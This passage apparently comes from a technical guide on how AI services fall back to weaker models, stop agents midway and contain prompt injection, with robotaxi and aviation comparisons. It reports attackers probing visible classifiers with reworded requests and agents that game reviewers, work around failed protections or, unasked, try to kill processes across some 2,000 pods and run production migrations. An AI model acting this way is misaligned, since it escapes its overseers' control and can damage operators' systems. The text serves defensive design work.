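When a web page may have manipulated the first model, it seems safer for the fallback model to write its own answer from the start, even though the user waits longer. If it continues a half-written answer, it keeps whatever the page got the first model to write.

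Unfinished tool calls need more care. Suppose the classifier fires just after Fable 5 has written a call to an email-sending tool. If the tool runs in the developer's own software, Anthropic tells developers to drop the call from the history before the next request. If it runs on Anthropic's servers, the developer keeps the call only if it has a result.

An application that runs each tool as soon as it receives the call could send an email and then erase the record of it, so Opus might send it again. Running tools only after the response is complete avoids this but makes the agent somewhat slower. Developers also have to configure fallbacks separately for any model that a tool calls, because the setting on the main request doesn't carry over.

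### Where requests go now

At launch, every switch from Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8. The destination now depends on both the subject of the request and the original model. The table combines information from Anthropic's developer guide and help pages, including *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Risky biology | Frontier AI development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
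|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | No recommended fallback in the API |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | No such classifier | Blocked outright |

Anthropic seems to send each flagged request to the strongest model that lacks the particular danger. Opus 5 can take over biology questions because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. But Anthropic restricts Opus 5's hacking abilities too, so cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Among the smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5, but Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback.

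The late-November version of the developer guide doesn't cover Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month. The design has stayed much the same across earlier models, but a developer using Fable 5.2 should check the model named in each response before assuming the table applies.

### How often Fable 5 falls back

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests flagged should be lower. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Flags probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share higher than this estimate.

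Reports from the same week also gave a far smaller figure, 0.03% of traffic. This was Anthropic's estimate for only the hidden limits it first placed on AI-development requests. The estimate left out safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which accounted for much of what users noticed. The two figures use different units and count different things, so they can both be right.

The average fallback rate across all users is a poor guide to a specialist's experience. In June, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to a less capable model on roughly 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

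When Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined system scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Counting refusals as failures instead lowered the score to 55.56%. It lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index by only about 0.2 percentage points, because few of the index's tasks triggered a classifier.

Performance dropped more on long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The switch may not explain the whole gap, because the diverted tasks covered different subjects and may have been harder. The difficulty of picking up another model's half-finished work is also a plausible reason.

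Some false positives are difficult to explain. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the only user input in one of these sessions was "hello!" Stored context could be the cause, since the classifiers read more than the user's message, but that is a guess.

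The launch figures predate the August biology update, which cut biology fallbacks by 85%. Anthropic expected the largest gains in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and in clinical work by healthcare professionals. Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by about 43%. But the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June increased fallbacks by flagging more routine coding, so an operator planning capacity needs its own recent measurements.

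### The limits Anthropic tried to hide

Fable 5's first system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, described a restriction on requests to help develop frontier AI models, for example by building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would stay in the conversation but give a weaker answer without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the passage.

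Anthropic named three ways to limit the model. It could modify the user's prompt or add steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

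The company worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect people willing to break those terms.

Anthropic's covert limits drew fierce criticism from people who often disagree about AI safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball as saying the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." Jeremy Howard of fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

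Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made a narrower objection in Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict its product, and found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but consistent. He objected to the hidden limits because they meant a researcher couldn't trust any answer about building models. Lambert asked why Anthropic didn't downgrade AI-research requests openly, as it did elsewhere.

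Anthropic agreed to do so on 10 June, the day after launch. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) records the switch to a visible Opus fallback on 11 June. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces the company's explanation that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. Hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

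Anthropic also warned that people would find the new safeguards easier to work around because they were visible. It would therefore have to make them broader and accept more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

As Mowshowitz explains, a visible downgrade lets an attacker test any wording and learn at once whether it passes. Some users were already joking, perhaps half-seriously, about avoiding words such as "improve" and adding "for safety reasons" to their requests. An attacker can do the same, as happened when Anthropic tried self-assessment for live blocking.

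Even so, Mowshowitz thought that hiding the limits was worse. If a hidden limit affects 0.03% of requests but users suspect it in 3%, the suspicion does more damage than the limit. Visibly switching models in ten times as many cases would, on this view, disrupt people less. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument seems right for any tool whose output people use as evidence. A researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may abandon a good idea because the code didn't work.

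Hiding limits from users also makes wrongly flagged requests harder to find. Users complain when a system wrongly refuses their requests, as Saltzer and Schroeder expected, but they have nothing specific to report when they get a plausible but poor answer. The operator therefore can't easily learn how precise the classifier is.

In its notice, the service can name the model that answered and the broad subject without giving the classifier's score or the phrase that raised it. An attacker still learns that the wording failed, so the operator needs to watch for accounts that send one variation after another. Anthropic charges for some refusals partly to discourage such probing.

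### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI had met the same problem four months earlier. In February, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could help a defender or an attacker.

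When classifiers detected signs of suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI sent the request to the less capable GPT-5.2. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) says OpenAI could reroute every request from an account after repeated flags. The user could then apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which verifies security professionals, or wait for the rerouting to end.

By April, according to Vaughan, users could see a notice in Codex and find the model's name in the response logs. The notice may not have reached everyone at first. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News user describes noticing on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that the responses were coming from GPT-5.2. This is only one post, so it's unclear how common the problem was, but users who get no notice can mistake a safety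 measure for a fault.

Developers reported false positives while working on login code, network protocols and even interface layout. GPT-5.2 also refused more security-related requests, so the fallback could be less helpful as well as less skilled. Vaughan suggests that developers state their defensive purpose at the start of a prompt. This is sensible advice for honest developers, but attackers can make the same claim.

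OpenAI's practice has since varied by product. A help page from June describes a different approach for GPT-5.6, in which suspicious requests trigger an extra check that may delay the answer. The user can wait or retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model. OpenAI says this control won't silently switch models in Codex. But in July Vaughan (2026) still described automatic rerouting in Codex, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2, so both methods may have been in use at the same time.

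OpenAI's API blocks requests instead of sending them to a less capable model. As of late November, OpenAI may return an error for a suspicious request from a customer whose data it doesn't retain. It may also temporarily withdraw access to the model from any customer whose traffic passes certain thresholds. A block is easier to interpret than an answer from an unexpected model, but the developer's application has to supply its own alternative.

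### What a fallback model needs

The fallback model has to lack the capability that made the original request dangerous. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, with its classifiers on, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An attacker can therefore still do whatever harm Opus 4.8 makes possible, and switching helps only to the extent that Opus 4.8 is less capable than Fable 5. If both models can carry out the attack, switching only slows the attacker down.

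The fallback model should also resist prompt injection at least as well as the model it replaces, but older models often don't. By Gray Swan's test, an agent that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 because of a suspected cyberattack becomes nearly three times as easy to fool. An attacker might force the switch for this reason.

So a hidden paragraph alone shouldn't cause the email assistant to change models. The assistant should first block the ways data can leave the account, as at Level 1, and keep its stronger model if it can. If another rule requires a weaker model, the sending tool should stay off until the conversation returns to the stronger one.

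Resistance to injection and willingness to refuse harmful users are separate qualities. The model behind Fable 5 refused 90.25% of malicious coding requests when Anthropic tested it without its classifiers, while the older Opus 4.8 refused 95.24%. When the tasks involved operating a computer, the model behind Fable 5 refused 85.71% and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%. Because neither model did better on both tests, an operator has to test the fallback on the tasks it will receive.

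The fallback must also handle the same tools and inputs. Anthropic generally rejects a request at the start if the developer names a fallback that doesn't support a feature the request uses. This is inconvenient, but it exposes the mismatch before an incident. Even after a request is accepted, the weaker model can choose the wrong tool or fill in the wrong address. Most Claude fallback models can't read the earlier model's stored reasoning, so any decision that matters later should appear in the ordinary text or in a separate task record.

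### Spare capacity

The last requirement is that the fallback model have enough capacity to handle a rise in flagged requests. Suppose a service receives 1 million requests an hour and its classifiers normally flag 3%, so the fallback handles 30,000. If the flag rate rises to 30%, perhaps because an update made a classifier too broad, the fallback receives 300,000, even though the total number of user requests hasn't changed.

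An operator who had doubled the usual capacity would still fall far short:

| Flag rate | Requests sent to the fallback | Answered, with capacity for 60,000 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 6% | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| 30% | 300,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 |

In the last row, 24% of all requests to the service end in a refusal. Anthropic warns developers of this problem and tells them to size the fallback's rate limits for the expected volume, or "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load." When the fallback is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal without attempting the retry, and may suggest a model for the developer to try directly.

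Handing off requests frees capacity on the stronger model, but the fallback may not be able to use it. The operator would need time to load the fallback onto the stronger model's machines, and Anthropic's rate limits apply to each model separately. Requests that Fable 5 declines also count against Fable 5's own limit.

If a conversation stays on the fallback after a request is flagged, the fallback handles more requests than the flag rate suggests. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 conversations of ten requests each, and the classifier flags the opening request in 30,000 of those conversations. Only 3% of all requests are flagged, but if the other nine requests in each flagged conversation also go to the fallback, it has to answer 300,000 requests, or 30% of the total. The operator should therefore measure how many requests the fallback serves as well as how many the classifier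 flags.

Each switch can also take more compute than an ordinary request, because the fallback has to process the whole conversation, while the original model could reuse work stored from earlier turns. An agent with a long history may put as much load on the fallback as dozens of short questions, so capacity estimates should count tokens as well as requests.

Ordinary monitoring can miss the shortage. The API returns a refusal as a successful response, so a dashboard that counts server errors shows no problem when users get no answer. Anthropic recommends recording every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and raising an alert when the gap between the two grows. *Fallbacks*, a guide to a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar problem in evaluations. A refused task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed, unless the tester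 sets the tool to report refusals as errors.

Retries can make a shortage worse. A model that refuses a request will usually refuse it again, and one turn can produce several refusals if an agent has helpers. Anthropic advises setting a retry limit for each request. The retry code also needs the fallback setting, or the requests most likely to need the fallback will be sent without it.

An operator can serve more requests from the reserved capacity by limiting the length of the fallback model's answers, which Anthropic's API allows for each named model. A second fallback on separate capacity would also help if it meets the same requirements. Once both are full, the service can queue non-urgent requests and plainly refuse the rest. Sending the overflow back to the stronger model with the block removed would make the service fail open just when its classifiers were flagging the most requests.

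## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

A service can cleanly refuse a request it hasn't started working on. But stopping an agent that has been working for an hour may leave its changes half finished, so the operator has to plan in advance how to stop it.

Suppose a coding agent is migrating 100,000 customer addresses from an old database table to a new one. It copies the addresses in batches, and will then switch the company's website to the new table and delete the old one. After it has copied 60,000 addresses, a classifier flags hidden text in a file that one of the agent's helpers has just opened. If the operator kills the agent now, it will do little harm, because the website still uses the old table. If the agent had switched the website before copying the addresses, killing it now would leave the website without addresses for 40,000 customers.

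Agents have attempted such work without being asked. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' mistakes includes attempts to run migrations on a production database, the live one that customers depend on.

What a sudden stop leaves behind depends on the work in progress:

| Work in progress | What a sudden stop can leave | A better way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Database changes grouped so that all or none take effect | Nothing, because the database cancels the group | Cut it off |
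| Copying records in separate batches | Two tables that disagree | Finish the batch, note the last record and keep the old table |
| Paying a supplier | A payment that the company's books don't show | Ask the bank whether the money went, then record it |
| Updating ten servers | Four servers on the new version and six on the old | Return the four to the old version |
| Work handed to subagents | Helpers that carry on unsupervised | Stop each helper separately |

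An unrecorded payment is dangerous because the next agent to read the books will probably pay again. Programmers guard against this by attaching a unique label to each payment request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the bank returns the first result and sends no more money.

An agent can also stop more processes than it should. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. By default, the classifier lets Claude delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, a sensible limit for any clean-up routine.

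### The order of steps

For the coding agent, an orderly stop could go like this:

1. **Stop new consequential actions.** The server that runs the agent's tools refuses every new database change, software release and outgoing message, whether the main agent or a subagent asks. Reading can continue.
2. **Finish or undo the current action.** Ordinary code lets the current batch of addresses finish and starts no more. If the agent has already switched the website, the code switches it back to the old table.
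3. **Revoke credentials.** The operator cancels the agent's database password, cloud access and keys to the code repository.
4. **Stop subagents.** The operator ends each helper, along with any background process or scheduled job that the agent created.
5. **Save a record.** The record holds the conversation, the tool calls and their results, the last address copied, and the text that set off the classifier.
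6. **Hand over.** A named person receives the record and a short account of what remains half done.

The first step in stopping an agent needs to be enforced in code. According to Anthropic, when a user tells Claude Code not to push changes, a classifier finds that boundary by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action. The boundary can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. For users who need a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces directly.

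Revoking credentials comes third because the clean-up may need them. If an attacker has stolen them, the operator should revoke them first and accept a half-finished migration. Any subagent the operator then fails to stop can no longer reach the database.

The second step depends on who asked for the action. If the payment was in the user's original request, the service can let it finish. If it first appeared after the agent read the suspicious file, the service should cancel it. The hidden text may have influenced the agent, so the agent shouldn't make that choice or improvise the clean-up. Engineers can write and test the undo procedure before the migration begins.

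Pausing everything until a person arrives is sometimes better than finishing the task or undoing it. But a paused migration can hold database locks that stop customers from changing their addresses, so the pause needs a time limit.

### Robotaxis and the minimal risk condition

Driverless cars face the same problem, with people in their way. Their engineers use the term "minimal risk condition", from the engineering society SAE's J3016 vocabulary for automated driving, for the stable, stopped state that a car brings itself to when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because the stop has to reduce the risk of a crash but need not minimize it, and safety is explicitly outside J3016's scope.

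Cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had five degraded states, ranked by how much driving ability remained. In the second, the car could finish its trip under stricter limits. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting investigation with California's utilities regulator. It consists of a report that the company commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Exponent counts the seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

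| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hit her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registered a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stopped with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car began to move again in order to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel readings put the car into a degraded state, and it began to stop |
| 8.8 s | The car came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

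Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car's sensors had largely lost sight of the pedestrian just before the impact, so its software placed her at the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this. Exponent adds that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

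The degraded state helped by accident, because the pedestrian's body was making a wheel slip. Without that state, Koopman writes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The pull-over was a clean-up routine that acted on a wrong assessment of the situation, and software agents can fail the same way. A routine that restores an old address table could erase corrections customers have made since the table was copied. It should first compare the old table with the current one and leave both alone if there are unexplained changes.

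Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car had restarted after a twentieth of a second. A system that relies on help from a person has to stay stopped long enough for that person to respond.

The record also reached people too slowly. According to interview notes in Quinn Emanuel's report, one remote worker could see and hear the bumps. Yet the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. A full video was available at 2:14, but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28, after processing the rest of the car's data. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging.

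### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed.

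City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is more than one for each car in the fleet. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. An operator can avoid such delays by reserving some staff for emergency calls.

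A modest rise in requests can overwhelm a team that normally copes. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer a request in 30 seconds, so together they handle 40 a minute. Each of 1,000 cars drives for an average of 30 minutes between requests. The cars then send about 33 requests a minute, and fewer than 20 cars are stopped at any time. Now a power cut shortens the gap between requests to 10 minutes. Once the staff are fully busy, the average stop in minutes is

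N/X − Z

where N is the number of cars, X the number of requests that the staff answer per minute, and Z the number of minutes a car drives between requests. That gives 1,000/40 − 10, or 15 minutes, with 600 cars standing still at any moment. The cars need help three times as often, but each stop lasts 30 times as long. Doubling the staff would cut the average stop to 2.5 minutes.

The same formula applies to agents that wait for human approval. An operator could use it to decide how many agents to run at once and to pause new tasks when the queue starts to grow.

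Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It began sending cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but the cars will also make more of these decisions without a person checking them.

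Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as calling the event an "operational management failure", and apparently not a software failure in the cars. Each car's decision to wait was cautious, but nobody had planned adequately for so many cars waiting at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society calls for emergency planning for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews.

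### Stranded robotaxis in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and that the cause was still under investigation. According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected failure had triggered the cars' safety stops. Some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and there were minor collisions. Police said no one was injured, but Gioino (2026) writes that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. If the suspected cause is right, one fault put the whole group into the same safe state at once, including cars on elevated roads, where passengers couldn't easily walk away.

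Waiting also uses up resources. On 4 July, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Similarly, a software agent's login can expire or its machine can shut down during a pause, so the operator should save the agent's record before pausing it.

The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car stranded on a rail crossing in November. With a train approaching and the barriers down, the car reversed through a barrier to get clear. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but this one had to move, so a fixed rule either to stop or to pull over would have failed in one of the two cases.

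### Air France 447

The person who takes over also needs to know which protections are no longer active. Airbus airliners have three sets of rules, called flight control laws, for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. In normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, meaning they no longer produce enough lift. Alternate law takes over after certain failures and removes some protections, including that one. In direct law, the control surfaces follow the stick.

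The 2012 final report by France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes a handover between these laws that went wrong. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet.

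The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. One pilot read out that the aircraft was in alternate law, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

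The notice of alternate law was on the screen and a pilot had read it aloud, but the crew didn't act on what it meant. The BEA found that startled pilots had trouble making sense of the failure, and that crews had little training in flying by hand at high altitude. A notice for an AI operator should therefore spell out the consequence. For example, "Nothing will now stop this agent from deleting the customer table" is more useful than "Review mode: alternate".

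In alternate law, the aircraft also made recovery harder by continuing to adjust its tailplane to match the pilot's nose-up commands. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, as though the correct move had caused the problem. An operator's dashboard has the same flaw if its alarm stops because the monitor has lost its data. The dashboard should show "no data" separately from "no attack".

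### When coding agents return control to the user

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both count how often an automatic reviewer blocks the agent's actions, and hand control back when the count reaches a limit. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a classifier. In Codex, it is a second agent, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The Codex limits below date from late May 2026 and may have changed, since OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review that summer.

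| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Blocks overall | 20 in a session | 10 within the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| At the limit | Auto mode pauses and the user approves actions | Codex gives a warning and aborts the turn |
| Continuing | Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode | The user can approve one blocked action for one retry, which the reviewer may still refuse |

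Users can't change Claude Code's limits. Its total of blocked actions carries over for the whole session and resets only when it reaches 20. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1 action in 100, a session would reach that limit after about 2,000 reviews. Codex would very rarely stop at that error rate, but an agent that had no more than nine blocks in every 50 reviews could keep trying, provided it never had three in a row.

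Handing the task to a person the first time an action is blocked would interrupt people too often. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials. OpenAI stops the run after repeated denials, partly to reduce the chance that the agent will game the reviewer.

If Claude Code runs from a script with no way to ask for approval, it has nobody to hand over to, and at either limit the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. An operator who runs agents overnight needs a separate rule to stop them, especially since agents sometimes work around a failed protection.

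### Approval fatigue

A handover helps only if the person looks carefully at the action the agent proposes. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

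Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, though the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison because it was making auto mode the default. The results matter for the limit of 20 blocks because that limit is most likely to return control to the user late in a long session, when they may already have answered many prompts.

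Switching from auto mode to manual approval can remove protection. Auto mode suspends permission rules that are broad enough to let an agent run any code, and those rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. As of June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had such rules. For them, many commands would then run without a classifier check or an approval prompt.

People are more critical of whole plans than of single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but approve nearly every permission prompt. Some of that gap probably comes from disagreements about how to do the work rather than about danger, but it suggests giving the person one summary to judge instead of a string of requests. For the address migration, the person could read that the agent has copied 60,000 of 100,000 addresses and no longer has access, and that the website still uses the old table.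 The summary should also include a warning that the old table must stay in place and a note that the rest can wait until morning.

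## Limiting who is affected and returning to full service

The hidden text that stopped the coding agent was in a single file. The operator still has to decide who else should have reduced service because of it, and what must happen before restoring full service.

### Scopes from one document to every user

| Scope | Evidence that justifies it | What the operator must build beforehand |
|---|---|---|
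| One document | A check flags the text before the model reads it | A quarantine for fetched pages and files |
| One request | A check flags what the user is asking for | A check that runs before the answer goes out, and an error that applications can recognise |
| One session | The model has already read the suspicious text | Tool permissions that the server can change for a single session |
| One account | Flags in several sessions, a strange sign-in or a planted memory | An identity that follows the user between devices, and a way to end all their sessions |
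| One customer organisation | Flags on many of its accounts, a poisoned shared file or a stolen service key | Identifiers for its users, separate keys for its projects, and a contact who answers at night |
| One capability, for everyone | A technique that works from any account, or a compromised tool | A switch for each tool and model, and a tested version of the service without it |
| All users | A serious attack on a shared part of the service that no narrower restriction stops | A master switch, and a status page that runs on separate machines |

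If the operator hasn't built what the last column lists for a row, it has to use the next row down. For example, if the server can't change tool permissions for a single session, the operator has to restrict the whole account.

Operators can also combine scopes. Blocking the supplier's page for every customer disrupts very little, because few of them want that page. It is a good quick measure, though an attacker can move the text to a new address. Turning off sending for every customer stops the theft wherever the text is, but it also affects people who never encountered it.

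The threshold rule for choosing a restriction level helps with scope too, if the operator applies it to every session that a wider restriction would cover. Take the invented figures for the email assistant, where one flag means a 0.8% chance of an attack. Suppose that when an attack is real, there is a 10% chance that the attacker has also reached any other given session of the same user, and a 0.1% chance for a colleague's session. With the usual background rate added, the best levels are:

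| Evidence | Flagged session | Same user's other sessions | A colleague's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 0.8%: read-only | 0.09%: nothing leaves the account | 0.011%: full service |
| A reviewer confirms the attack | 100%: AI off | 10%: AI off | 0.11%: nothing leaves the account |

Stronger evidence about one session therefore justifies a wider restriction as well as a harsher one. How the attack spreads matters just as much. If the white paragraph is in a shared file that half the office opens each morning, the chance that a colleague is affected is nearer 50% than 0.1%, and the operator should restrict the whole organisation immediately.

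Evidence for the wider scopes has to come from many requests, so someone must keep a record of them. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 partly for this reason, and admits that the policy has hurt it with customers. Some businesses won't let a provider store their conversations at all. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these businesses that flags misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. The system entered public beta in November.

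### Per-user identifiers in OpenAI's API

Suppose a company uses OpenAI's API to run a programming course for 5,000 students, and one of them keeps asking for attack code. OpenAI sees suspicious requests from a single customer and may have no way to tell the students apart.

OpenAI lets the customer attach a "safety identifier" to each end user's requests. Without identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the whole organisation's access to its restricted cybersecurity models. If each student has a unique identifier, OpenAI may instead revoke access for a single student, after human review and warnings. The identifier can be a random label that doesn't reveal who the student is, provided it stays the same from one request to the next.

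Limiting individual users by identifier depends on the customer's honesty and on how hard it is to open a new account. A student who signs up ten times gets ten identifiers, and a hostile customer could invent a new "user" for every request, so OpenAI keeps the option of limiting the whole organisation.

OpenAI limits its permissions as narrowly as its restrictions. Approval for one of its cybersecurity programmes covers a specific combination of person or service, workspace or API project, model, and product. A key stolen from another project therefore shouldn't give the same access, and OpenAI can withdraw one project's approval without affecting the others.

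### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off some of its users, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given to a small group of security partners.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The R Street Institute, a think tank, writes that Anthropic had disabled both models for all users by midnight.

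Americans could lawfully have kept their access, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet connection or a billing address shows at most where somebody is, while the order applied by nationality, so it covered a French engineer visiting Boston but not an American student in Paris. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so guessing at nationality would have been risky.

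To comply with a restriction that it can't apply selectively, an operator has to shut the service down for everyone. Anthropic could turn off each model separately, so its other models stayed on and customers could move their work to them. But it had no way to block only the group of people that the order named, and no time to build one. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

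It is less clear what Anthropic should have built. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality. The R Street Institute doubts that such controls can work for software, because export enforcement relies on tracking physical goods by serial number. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people in case of such an order would also give thieves a tempting target.

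It seems more worthwhile for an operator to prepare on a smaller scale, by verifying a limited group of customers in advance, such as hospitals, banks and government agencies, and keeping a version of the service that only they can reach. When a restriction arrives that the operator can't apply precisely, those customers could keep working while everyone else waits. The operator would still need to know whether the restriction covered those customers' employees.

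### How serious the jailbreak was

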